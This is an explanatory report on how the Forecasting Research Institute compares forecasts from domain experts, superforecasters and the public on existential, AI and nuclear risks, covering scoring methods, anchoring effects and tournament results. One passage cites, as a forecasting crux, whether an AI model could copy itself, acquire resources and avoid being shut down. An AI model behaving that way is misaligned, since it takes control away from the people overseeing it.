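# How the Forecasting Research Institute compares forecasts by the public, experts and superforecasters

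## The three groups and the reasons for comparing them

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) studies how people make forecasts and how to make those forecasts more accurate and useful. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who has studied forecasting since the 1980s, co-founded it and is its chief scientist. FRI announced its launch in December 2022, with a core team that included Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, who is now FRI's director of research. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes grants for work on global catastrophic risks, has funded several of FRI's projects.

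Much of FRI's work involves asking different groups of people the same question and comparing their forecasts. It might ask how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause human extinction by 2100, or what share of American working hours will involve AI in 2030. The three groups are domain experts, whom FRI recruits for their knowledge of the subject; superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts; and members of the public. FRI made such comparisons in a 2022 tournament on existential risk, in a later survey on nuclear risk, and from 2025 in a monthly survey on AI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

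Numbers matter here because words are vague. Tetlock told a conference in June 2026 that experts like phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). He added that eminent people have little to gain from giving a precise figure, since at best they tie with everyone else and at worst they lose standing.

Karger made the case for comparing groups in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). People at congressional hearings and policy workshops on existential risk assume the risks are large enough to matter but rarely state the probability they start from. Estimates from experts and accurate forecasters give everyone else specific numbers to disagree with. Karger said both groups might be wrong, but readers can at least see what they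 believe. The model for this work is the regular survey of professional forecasters on inflation and growth, which has run since the 1960s.

Experts understand the mechanisms involved, such as how engineers train an AI model or how a nuclear crisis escalates, and governments consult them. But few experts have a score that shows how well they predict. Superforecasters have such a score but often have no special knowledge of the subject. Most members of the public have neither, so their answers show what people believe without specialist knowledge or forecasting practice. The makeup of the public group varies from study to study. For LEAP, FRI drew mainly on people who had already put a lot of effort into its earlier online projects, so they are not typical members of the public.

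### What the superforecasters' record covers

The idea of comparing experts with outsiders comes from a project Tetlock reported in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Specialists estimated the probabilities of political and economic events one, three or five years ahead, both inside and outside their own fields. Within their fields, they struggled to forecast more accurately than specialists from other fields, or than a simple extrapolation of past rates for leadership changes, policy changes and economic indicators.

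Popular retellings wrongly claim the project showed that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, as Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The project's main results did not extend beyond five years, so they don't show that longer-range forecasting is futile either. The 2024 paper scores a small set of the project's longer forecasts, which participants made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. This suggests that the value of expertise depends on the subject, but the evidence is thin because the samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think.

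Tetlock's next large project, the Good Judgment Project, entered a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, and gave the name "superforecasters" to the most accurate 2% of forecasters in a given year. A smaller number earned the label later through Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site whose operator adds its best performers to the pool. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes both routes. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that the scores of the top 2% did not fall back towards the average in the following years, as would be expected if they had merely been lucky.

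The team's record is strong on the questions it faced. Over four years and more than 400 questions, its average error scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of the official control group, rival research teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified material, according to Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*. (The market is a weaker proxy for domain experts than it looks. Analysts tend to specialise, and the questions ranged widely.)

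The organisers wanted quick feedback, though, so those questions covered events that would soon be settled. They also kept to events that question-writers had put between 10% and 90% likely, such as the fall of the Assad regime in 2013, the gap between German and Spanish bond yields, and casualties in naval clashes in the South China Sea. Human extinction meets neither condition. When the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and his co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade", Tetlock and colleagues defended the record but conceded that its reach was limited. They wrote that nobody had tested whether their methods of selection and training produce people who can judge rare disasters, and that there are sound statistical reasons to expect superforecasters' advantage to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. The record is also mostly about politics and economics, so it doesn't show whether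 someone who forecasts bond yields well can also forecast what AI systems will do in 2060.

### Scoring a forecast, and the trouble with 2100

Before a forecast can be scored, someone must decide what happened. This step is called resolution, and FRI writes the criteria for it before anyone forecasts. Ideally, a question is clear enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what the words mean. For the 2022 tournament, FRI defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, and a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity (over 800 million people today) dying within five years.

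FRI usually reports a group's answer as its median forecast, which is the middle answer when they are sorted from lowest to highest. If five people say 1%, 2%, 3%, 10% and 60%, the median is 3%, while the average is 15.2% because the 60% answer pulls it up. The median therefore resists extreme answers, but it also hides them, which matters when a minority is very worried.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. Subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the probability, square the difference, and average over all the questions. Lower is better. Take two forecasts, 10% and 25%, for an event that then happens:

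- the 10% forecast scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81
- the 25% forecast scores (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625

If the event had not happened, the 10% forecast would have scored 0.01 and the 25% forecast 0.0625, so the lower forecast would have scored better. Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the probability is 25% has an expected score of 0.25 × 0.5625 + 0.75 × 0.0625 = 0.1875 if they report 25%, and a worse expected score of 0.21 if they report 10%.

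The score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If an event does not happen, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% score 0.0001 and 0.000001. That difference has almost no effect on an average, even though one forecaster thinks the event is ten times as likely as the other does. For such events, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers suggest logarithmic scoring, which heavily penalizes anyone who gave a tiny probability to something that then happened.

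Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, and most of the forecasters will be dead before anybody can. Even then, a single outcome will reveal little about who forecasts better. If humanity is still here, a forecaster who gave extinction a 2% chance and one who gave it 10% will both have scores close to zero. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be able to score the forecasts. Old forecasts don't help much either. An Open Philanthropy review, *How feasible is long-range forecasting*, found it hard to learn much from past exercises because forecasters had often stated predictions too loosely to check and had rarely attached probabilities.

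One way around this is to identify who is accurate on questions that resolve soon, then look at their forecasts for later dates. LEAP includes both near and distant dates partly for this purpose. The method works only if people who are accurate on short-range questions are also accurate on long-range ones.

FRI has also used a scoring method that doesn't require knowing the outcome. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) set out much of the programme that FRI went on to pursue, and proposed supplementing "gold-standard" scoring against events with "silver-standard" scoring against other people's judgments. Their preferred version is reciprocal scoring, in which the organisers split accurate forecasters at random into two teams, ask each member to predict the other team's median forecast, and reward those who come closest. Forecasters learn their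 results within days instead of decades.

Such a rule does not obviously reward telling the truth. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a small example. Three people must say how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. They could win by all saying zero without doing any work, or by all saying 500 million after serious modelling. If one of them always does the work and the other two know it, those two must do the work as well to match that person's answer, so saying zero no longer wins.

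The argument needs a further assumption, that people who do the work arrive at the same answer. In the paper's formal model, each forecaster receives an imperfect but unbiased signal of the true value θ and chooses a forecast f to maximise

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e),

where α is how much she cares about the truth, f̄ is the average of the other forecasts, π is the size of the prize and C(e) is the cost of her effort. Her best forecast is a weighted average of what she thinks is true and what she thinks the others will say. If she takes the others to be as unbiased as she is, the two are the same number, and she reports her honest view. If she thinks they are too optimistic, the two come apart, and the prize pulls her towards an answer she does not believe. On a question like AI risk, where careful people disagree widely, this is a serious weakness.

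The paper also considers other problems. A forecaster may withhold information that she expects the other team to miss. This is less of a problem with large teams. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. Laziness and collusion between friends on opposite teams need cruder remedies, such as anonymity and visible contributions to the team's discussion.

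One experiment has tested reciprocal scoring directly. In June 2021 the researchers asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned participants to compete for prizes on Brier scores, to compete on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), or to enter a lottery in which accuracy did not count. On the main measure, a standardised error where lower is better, the median was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the Brier scoring group but better than the lottery group.

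So people who try to predict what good forecasters will say can do about as well as people who try to predict the outcome itself, at least over a few weeks. But the superforecasters in that experiment were competing on Brier scores, which tied the exercise to real outcomes. When two teams predict each other's forecasts for 2100, their scores don't depend on what actually happens, so a mistake that both teams share won't lower either team's score.

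### Why the groups might differ

Suppose experts' median probability for some catastrophe is several times that of superforecasters, and the outcome will not be known for decades. The groups may differ in what they know or how they were recruited, or the wording of the question may have affected their answers, among other possible explanations.

The natural explanation for the disagreement is that one group knows more than the other. Experts may understand something that superforecasters have missed, or superforecasters may have a better sense of how rarely such alarms come true. Karger allowed for both possibilities in the interview. If this explanation is right, the better-informed group should do better on related questions that resolve soon, and the groups should move closer together once they have heard each other's arguments.

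Recruitment could produce the same gap even between people with the same knowledge. Few people devote a career to a danger they think negligible, and among specialists, the most worried may be the most willing to fill in a long survey. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which researchers on theoretical AI were more likely to respond and more likely to be concerned about AI's effects. The standard remedy is reweighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches a target population. If a group makes up a tenth of the people invited but a fifth of those who answer, each of its members counts as half a person and everyone else as slightly more than one. Reweighting corrects only for traits that the researchers have measured, and it cannot correct an unrepresentative invitation list.

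The groups' forecasts may also differ because they interpret the same question differently. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, says a badly defined question can produce "100 people forecasting 100 different questions". He gives the example of a question that asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by certain dates. Mayland looked up the rules of the institute that awards the prizes and found that it waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution. He therefore forecast whether the institute would recognise a solution by each date, whereas a mathematician who hadn't read the rules would forecast whether a proof would exist by then.

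The answer format also matters. Someone who thinks an event has a one-in-a-million chance must write 0.0001% if the survey asks for a percentage. A person who uses only whole percentages must choose between zero and 1%, and 1% is ten thousand times too high. A public median of 1% for such an event may therefore reflect a habit of rounding as much as what people believe. Superforecasters have more practice with small fractions than most people do, but Karger concedes that researchers do not yet know how to elicit very low probabilities from anyone.

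## The 2022 existential risk tournament and its public survey

FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to answer 59 questions about threats to humanity, some due to resolve within two years and others about 2100. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) gives these group sizes, but some of FRI's own posts swap them. Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they made their AI forecasts before most people had used a chatbot.

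### How the tournament worked

FRI worked with Good Judgment Inc., a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, to recruit the superforecasters. To find experts, FRI contacted universities, companies and think tanks, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Analysts screened the applicants by their publications and work history. They chose 80 experts: 32 in AI, 12 in nuclear weapons, 12 in biological threats, 9 in climate change, and 15 "general" experts who study long-run risks to humanity.

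The tournament had four stages. Participants first made their forecasts privately. They then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, FRI merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth, each team read another team's forecasts and reasoning. By the end, participants had written more than five million words.

FRI paid for both accuracy and persuasion. It set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, based on the accuracy of the short-range forecasts. Teammates also voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners got cash prizes. For 2100, FRI asked participants for their own forecasts and for predictions of what the superforecasters and the experts would say. It paid for accuracy only on the two predictions, using a version of the reciprocal scoring described earlier. It did not pay for the accuracy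 of participants' own 2100 forecasts, which are the results people usually quote.

### The forecasts for 2100

| Event by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
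| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

The experts in the first two rows come from every field. Those in the other rows specialize in the threat concerned, so these groups are small. Only about 30 AI experts answered the AI questions.

For longer horizons, the gap between AI experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of AI-caused extinction shrinks as a ratio but grows in percentage points. The experts' median forecast for extinction by 2030 was 0.02%, 200 times the superforecasters' 0.0001%. The medians for 2050 were 1.1% and 0.03%, and for 2100 the experts' median was only about eight times as high. In percentage points, the gap grows from 0.02 for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100.

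Some of the superforecasters' optimism about AI comes from doubt that very capable systems will arrive soon. In a later survey, FRI asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence or something similarly transformative would exist by 2070. Their median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, still well below the 3% that AI experts gave without that assumption.

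Members of each group also disagreed enormously, which the medians don't show. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered the question on AI extinction by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding estimates of exactly zero. Most AI experts gave estimates between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. The 100 billion figure exaggerates the practical disagreement, though, because it depends on the tiny estimates at the bottom. A forecaster's move from one in a billion to one in a trillion would probably not change any decision.

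Each group's median is easier to estimate. For extinction from any cause, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about twice the lower end for the superforecasters' median, and about three times the lower end for the domain experts'. These intervals account for chance in who was sampled, but not for recruitment bias or each forecaster's own uncertainty. The Unjournal commissioned public reviews of FRI's report, including *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024), and the reviewers asked for further statistical measures and inference. In a later AI-assisted comparison, The Unjournal found that the journal version had not met this request.

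### Why months of debate changed so little

FRI had expected the groups to move towards each other as they argued. Morris reports that on the questions where they had disagreed most, they disagreed almost as much at the end. AI extinction was a partial exception. The AI experts' median fell from 6% in the private first stage to 3% at the end, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he didn't put much weight on this change. It is statistically significant if the forecasts are independent, but the participants had spent months talking to each other, and news about AI safety could have reassured the experts during those months.

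Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think the stalemate is less puzzling if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where no result was going to embarrass them, than if they were impartially weighing faint clues about the future. Karger and colleagues point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The difference between near and distant forecasts is weak evidence, because someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable would make the same forecasts.

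*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the fifth of participants who best predicted other people's answers with the fifth who predicted them worst. Among superforecasters, the best predictors put the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4% and the worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that people who best understand their opponents' arguments settle on lower estimates of the risk.

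A simpler explanation is that people tend to assume others think roughly as they do, and the medians they had to predict were low. Participants who assumed that everyone agreed with them would have scored well if their own forecast was 1% and badly if it was 30%, regardless of how well they understood the other side.

In April and May 2023, FRI ran a smaller study to find out why people still disagreed. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts concerned about it. Participants forecast the probability of "existential catastrophe", which meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics'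 median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three credited an outside development, the attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The researchers considered four possible explanations. One was that the groups had not understood each other or had not tried hard enough. The researchers found moderate evidence against this, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

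Another possible explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. To test this, participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. They gave one conditional forecast for each possible answer. Suppose a concerned participant starts at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. She would drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not. (The average of these two forecasts, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is still 25%.) At least half of each group found a question roughly as informative as this one. But a question can change both groups' forecasts without narrowing the gap between them. The best question for narrowing it was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself,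 acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants' conditional forecasts implied that settling this question would shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The longer-term forecasts explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform humans at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the concerned). They also gave similar chances of AI causing extinction or other severe harm, such as halving the population, within the next thousand years (30% for the sceptics, 40% for the concerned). But they disagreed about timing. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics.

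The disagreement reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. If starting points like these cause the disagreement, it can persist even when both groups know the same facts, and sharing information will not resolve it quickly. The evidence is limited because FRI chose these 22 people for how strongly they disagreed, and it found the concerned ones through its funder's staff and the wider effective altruism community. People with weaker views might have been easier to persuade.

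The two groups in the original tournament were closer on what to do about the risks. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both gave the largest share to AI. They also agreed on many of the short-range questions, so the answers to those questions could provide little evidence about which group was right about 2100. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found that the groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 resolved questions.

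### The public's answers in percentages and in odds

Separately from the tournament, FRI surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. This public sample was therefore more educated than the general population. Its median forecast was a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction from AI, both between the medians of the superforecasters and the experts.

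FRI then asked the same people again in a different way. It showed them ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median estimate for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, and for extinction from AI to 1 in 30 million.

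The new answer for extinction, 1 in 15,000,000, was 750,000 times smaller than the old one of 5% (1 in 20). For AI, the new answer was 600,000 times smaller than the old one of 2% (1 in 50). By comparison, the largest gap between experts and superforecasters in the table above is a factor of eight.

The likely cause is anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards numbers a person already has in mind. People asked for a percentage think of numbers from 1 to 99, so they express "very unlikely" as 1% or 5%. People shown a list that includes lightning strikes and the chance of a newborn becoming president think of much smaller numbers. Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris an example of the first effect. He recalled Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, telling a *New York Times* podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI, and then putting the chance of it causing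 human extinction at about 15%.

The percentage format did not keep everyone above 1%, however. In the same format, the public's median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.001%.

The follow-up changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it cannot show how much each contributed. When FRI repeated the exercise without the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have no firm idea of such small probabilities, or they may have meant that the event was as unlikely as anything they had been shown.

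The answer format may also matter. In *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication*, Savadori and Pighin (2025) describe a bias in which people perceive a risk as higher when it is written as "1 in X". Someone alarmed by "1 in 1,000" but not by 0.1% would need a larger X to express the same lack of worry. However, their experiments tested how people read stated risks, while FRI's respondents gave their own estimates.

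FRI also asked the graduates in what year humanity would go extinct. Their median answer was 2500, compared with 6261 for the experts and 15,000 for the superforecasters. If the yearly risk is constant and extinction by 2500 is as likely as not, the chance of extinction by 2100 is about 11%, which is far closer to the graduates' 5% than to their 1 in 15 million. The 1 in 15 million figure therefore shouldn't be treated as the public's real belief. The question about years has its own anchors, and 2500 is a suspiciously round number, but the three answers look more like separate guesses than one belief expressed in different units.

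Karger said in September 2024 that FRI had not yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. The effect may be smaller for them, because most of the experts already had views on these risks before the tournament and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But the effect on the public was so large that even a much weaker one would matter. If odds and examples cut the superforecasters' median of 0.38% by a factor of a thousand and the AI experts' median of 3% by a factor of ten thousand, both would be close to 1 in 300,000 and the gap between the groups would almost disappear.

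Besides the answer boxes, FRI's background material on AI risk may have anchored forecasts in the tournament. It listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. Both groups received the material, so it explains the gap only if experts were more inclined to defer to it.

FRI has since started testing formats on questions with known answers. Karger demonstrated the idea on Rodriguez, who first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, closer to the correct answer of around 1 in 50,000. Karger himself said that one success proves nothing. In a larger experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, some formats were producing more accurate low-probability forecasts than others, but only a few hundred people had taken part by then. Even a format that works for bee stings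 might not work for extinction, which has no past frequency to learn from.

### Who took part, and how hard they tried

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. Critics therefore suspect that the experts' higher forecasts reflect the community they came from. Karger accepts that the experts were a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the project and does not claim that they represent experts in general.

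That answer is honest, but it does not resolve the objection. About 44% of the experts had also spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. People who study these dangers closely often belong to a community that worries about them, so the tournament's results cannot separate the effect of the experts' knowledge from the effect of how they came to take part.

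Participants who rated one threat highly tended to rate the others highly too, including threats with little obvious connection. Some people may simply be more pessimistic. Karger suggests that they may instead believe the world is fragile, or expect AI to make biological and nuclear dangers worse, but he concedes that he cannot distinguish these explanations from general pessimism using the data.

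Dropout was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters. Karger calls this a big problem for measuring how far people changed their minds, since the experts who left might have moved more or less than those who stayed. He is less worried about the headline median forecasts, because the people who remained hardly changed theirs. He also suggests that those who left would not have moved much either, but this is a guess. Because of the dropout, FRI used a survey instead of a months-long tournament for its later work on nuclear risk.

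Several participants also complained that the debate was thin. One said that only about a third of his team took part in the discussion. Others remembered forecasters who thought an event more likely by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and one who put the number of humans still to be born at less than 100. By the time superforecasters and experts met in mixed teams, they had been taking part in the tournament for months, and there were too many questions to discuss any of them properly.

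Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, agrees that their quality varied and that some exchanges sounded like two ten-year-olds arguing. He also thinks the tournament got more engagement from experts and superforecasters than any earlier study of these risks, and that critics can always ask for more hours. The follow-up partly supports him, because sceptics and concerned participants still disagreed widely after dozens of hours of closer discussion on a single topic. If he ran the tournament again, he would ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure.

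## Nuclear risk and the first accuracy results, 2024 and 2025

FRI's next large comparison covered only nuclear war and took participants hours instead of months. FRI surveyed three groups in 2024 with the Open Nuclear Network, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risk. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked for the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, a century after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They defined this as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within a five-year period, a much lower threshold than the 2022 tournament's, which was over 800 million deaths.

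| Group | Number of people | Median forecast | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |

FRI drew the public sample from participants in its earlier studies. It had found them through Facebook advertisements aimed at people interested in topics such as global news and geopolitics, so they probably followed world affairs more closely than most people. They answered a shortened version of the survey for a small fee.

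Their 10% looks high compared with the other groups' answers but low compared with opinion polls. In February 2024, 67% of American adults told pollsters that a nuclear war within ten years was "very likely" or "fairly likely". The poll used a different sample and did not specify a death toll, but the difference still suggests that it is risky to compare verbal answers with percentages.

### Experts recruited from the nuclear field

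FRI found its experts through professional networks, the staff pages of relevant organisations and the author lists of reports. It also asked prospective participants to nominate two people who would largely agree with their views on nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree. Experts needed five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. Of the 239 who registered, 171 qualified and 110 completed the first of two surveys.

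Critics of the 2022 tournament suspected that the experts' ties to the effective altruism movement explained their high forecasts. That explanation fits this survey less well, because FRI recruited experts through the nuclear-policy profession and their median forecast was still five times the superforecasters'. However, people who fear nuclear war may be more likely to enter the field.

Experts and superforecasters had similar outlooks on nuclear policy. Participants chose among three statements on each of four disputed issues, such as whether deterrence is fragile and whether countries should aim for total disarmament. Williams and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the two groups, but with only 41 superforecasters they could have missed a moderate difference.

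They also asked how likely various events were before 2030, and how each would change the forecast of a catastrophe by 2045.

| Event before 2030 | Probability: experts | Probability: superforecasters | Change in catastrophe risk: experts | Change in catastrophe risk: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 19% | ×2.3 | ×1.9 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 30% | ×1.5 | ×1.2 |
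| Fighting between Russia and the US kills 500 | 5% | 1.8% | ×3.1 | ×2.8 |
| A state launches nuclear weapons in the mistaken belief that it is under attack | 1.3% | 0.1% | ×3 | ×3 |
| A nuclear weapon explodes by accident | 1% | 0.05% | ×1 | ×1 |

The groups largely agreed about how much each event would matter and how likely the more probable events were. They differed most on the rarest events, where the experts' medians were 13 and 20 times the superforecasters'. This may be because experts know of dangers in command systems that superforecasters underrate. But the gap could also arise if many experts wrote 1% to mean "very unlikely", the rounding habit described earlier. Experts did not always give the higher probability. Superforecasters put the chance that some state other than Iran would acquire nuclear weapons at 5%, while experts put it at 1%.

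The superforecasters' 1% for a catastrophe is also hard to reconcile with the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave a median of 1.8% to nuclear weapons reducing the human population by at least 10% by 2050. Any such war would also kill more than 10 million people, the threshold for a catastrophe, so the catastrophe should have had the higher probability. If the yearly risk is constant, 1.8% by 2050 is equivalent to about 1.4% by 2045, so the tournament's later end date does not explain the difference. The two studies used different groups of superforecasters, and months of reading about extinction may have raised the 2022 forecasts. The experts' medians are consistent, at 3.4% for the larger disaster and 5% for the smaller, although only 12 nuclear experts answered in 2022.

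### What the policies would change

The second survey asked about policies. Six of them applied to nuclear-armed states generally:

- a secure crisis communications network between leaders
- "failsafe reviews", in which each state looks for ways its weapons could be used by accident or mistake
- ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests
- a treaty to stop producing material for bombs
- an end to the US president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike
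- limits on AI in nuclear command systems

The median expert thought that all six policies together would halve the risk of a catastrophe, and the median superforecaster thought they would cut it by 42%. Because the experts started from a risk of 5% and the superforecasters from 1%, these cuts amount to 2.5 and 0.42 percentage points respectively. A government deciding how much to spend on the policies would therefore expect about six times the benefit if it used the experts' figures.

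Both groups doubted that governments would act. For the communications network, which experts rated the most effective of the six, the median expert gave a 15% chance of implementation and the median superforecaster 10%. Assuming a non-profit team had $500 million to spend on getting it adopted, the medians were 25% and 18%.

Officials use estimates of this kind. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites the journalist Bob Woodward's account of a US intelligence assessment from autumn 2022. The assessment gave a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. But researchers would need many nuclear attacks and near misses to learn whether anyone's nuclear forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. Evidence about who forecasts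 well therefore has to come from more ordinary events.

### ForecastBench as a test of people

FRI built ForecastBench to test AI systems but needed human scores for comparison. In July 2024, Karger, Chen and colleagues (*ForecastBench*, 2024) asked the public and superforecasters the same 200 questions. Some were about data series, such as whether protests in Niger would rise by at least 10%. Others came from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

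The public sample was 500 people recruited through Prolific and Facebook advertisements. Each spent about an hour answering 20 random questions. The 39 superforecasters had nine days. They also began with 20 random questions each, but from about halfway through they could read one another's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions.

Karger and colleagues scored each group's median forecast on outcomes up to 180 days ahead. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.096 and the public's was 0.121, a statistically significant difference. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, and the public's median improved on that score by about 84% as much as the superforecasters' median did. The public's median was more accurate than the superforecasters' on 22% of the questions.

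The difference reflects skill, time and teamwork, and the study can't separate their effects. Good Judgment, the company that supplies superforecasters to clients, complained in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the superforecasters had worked "largely alone, with minimal updating". The complaint about updating is fair, but the group stage took up roughly half of the exercise. The superforecasters had better conditions than the public, whose one advantage was that its median drew on more answers per question, an average of 49 against the superforecasters' eight.

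Market prices probably helped the public too. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that the human question set included the current market price for all 90 market questions. Someone with no idea of the answer could copy the price and do fairly well. The gap between the groups was smaller on market questions (0.074 against 0.089) than on data questions (0.118 against 0.153). But the superforecasters did more than copy the price. On the 57 market questions that had resolved by August 2026, they scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100.

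AI systems have since caught up with these 2024 human scores, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). In a separate contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026).

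### The tournament's first 38 results

In September 2025, FRI published the first accuracy scores from the 2022 tournament in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Those scores cover questions on bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. By then, 38 of 172 questions had resolved. That total presumably counts each date separately, since the tournament had 59 questions.

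Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Experts tended to expect faster technological change than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts would probably have been more accurate than superforecasters in a tournament with more questions on AI and fewer on climate.

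Individual participants were no more accurate than two very simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions suited these rules because they were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

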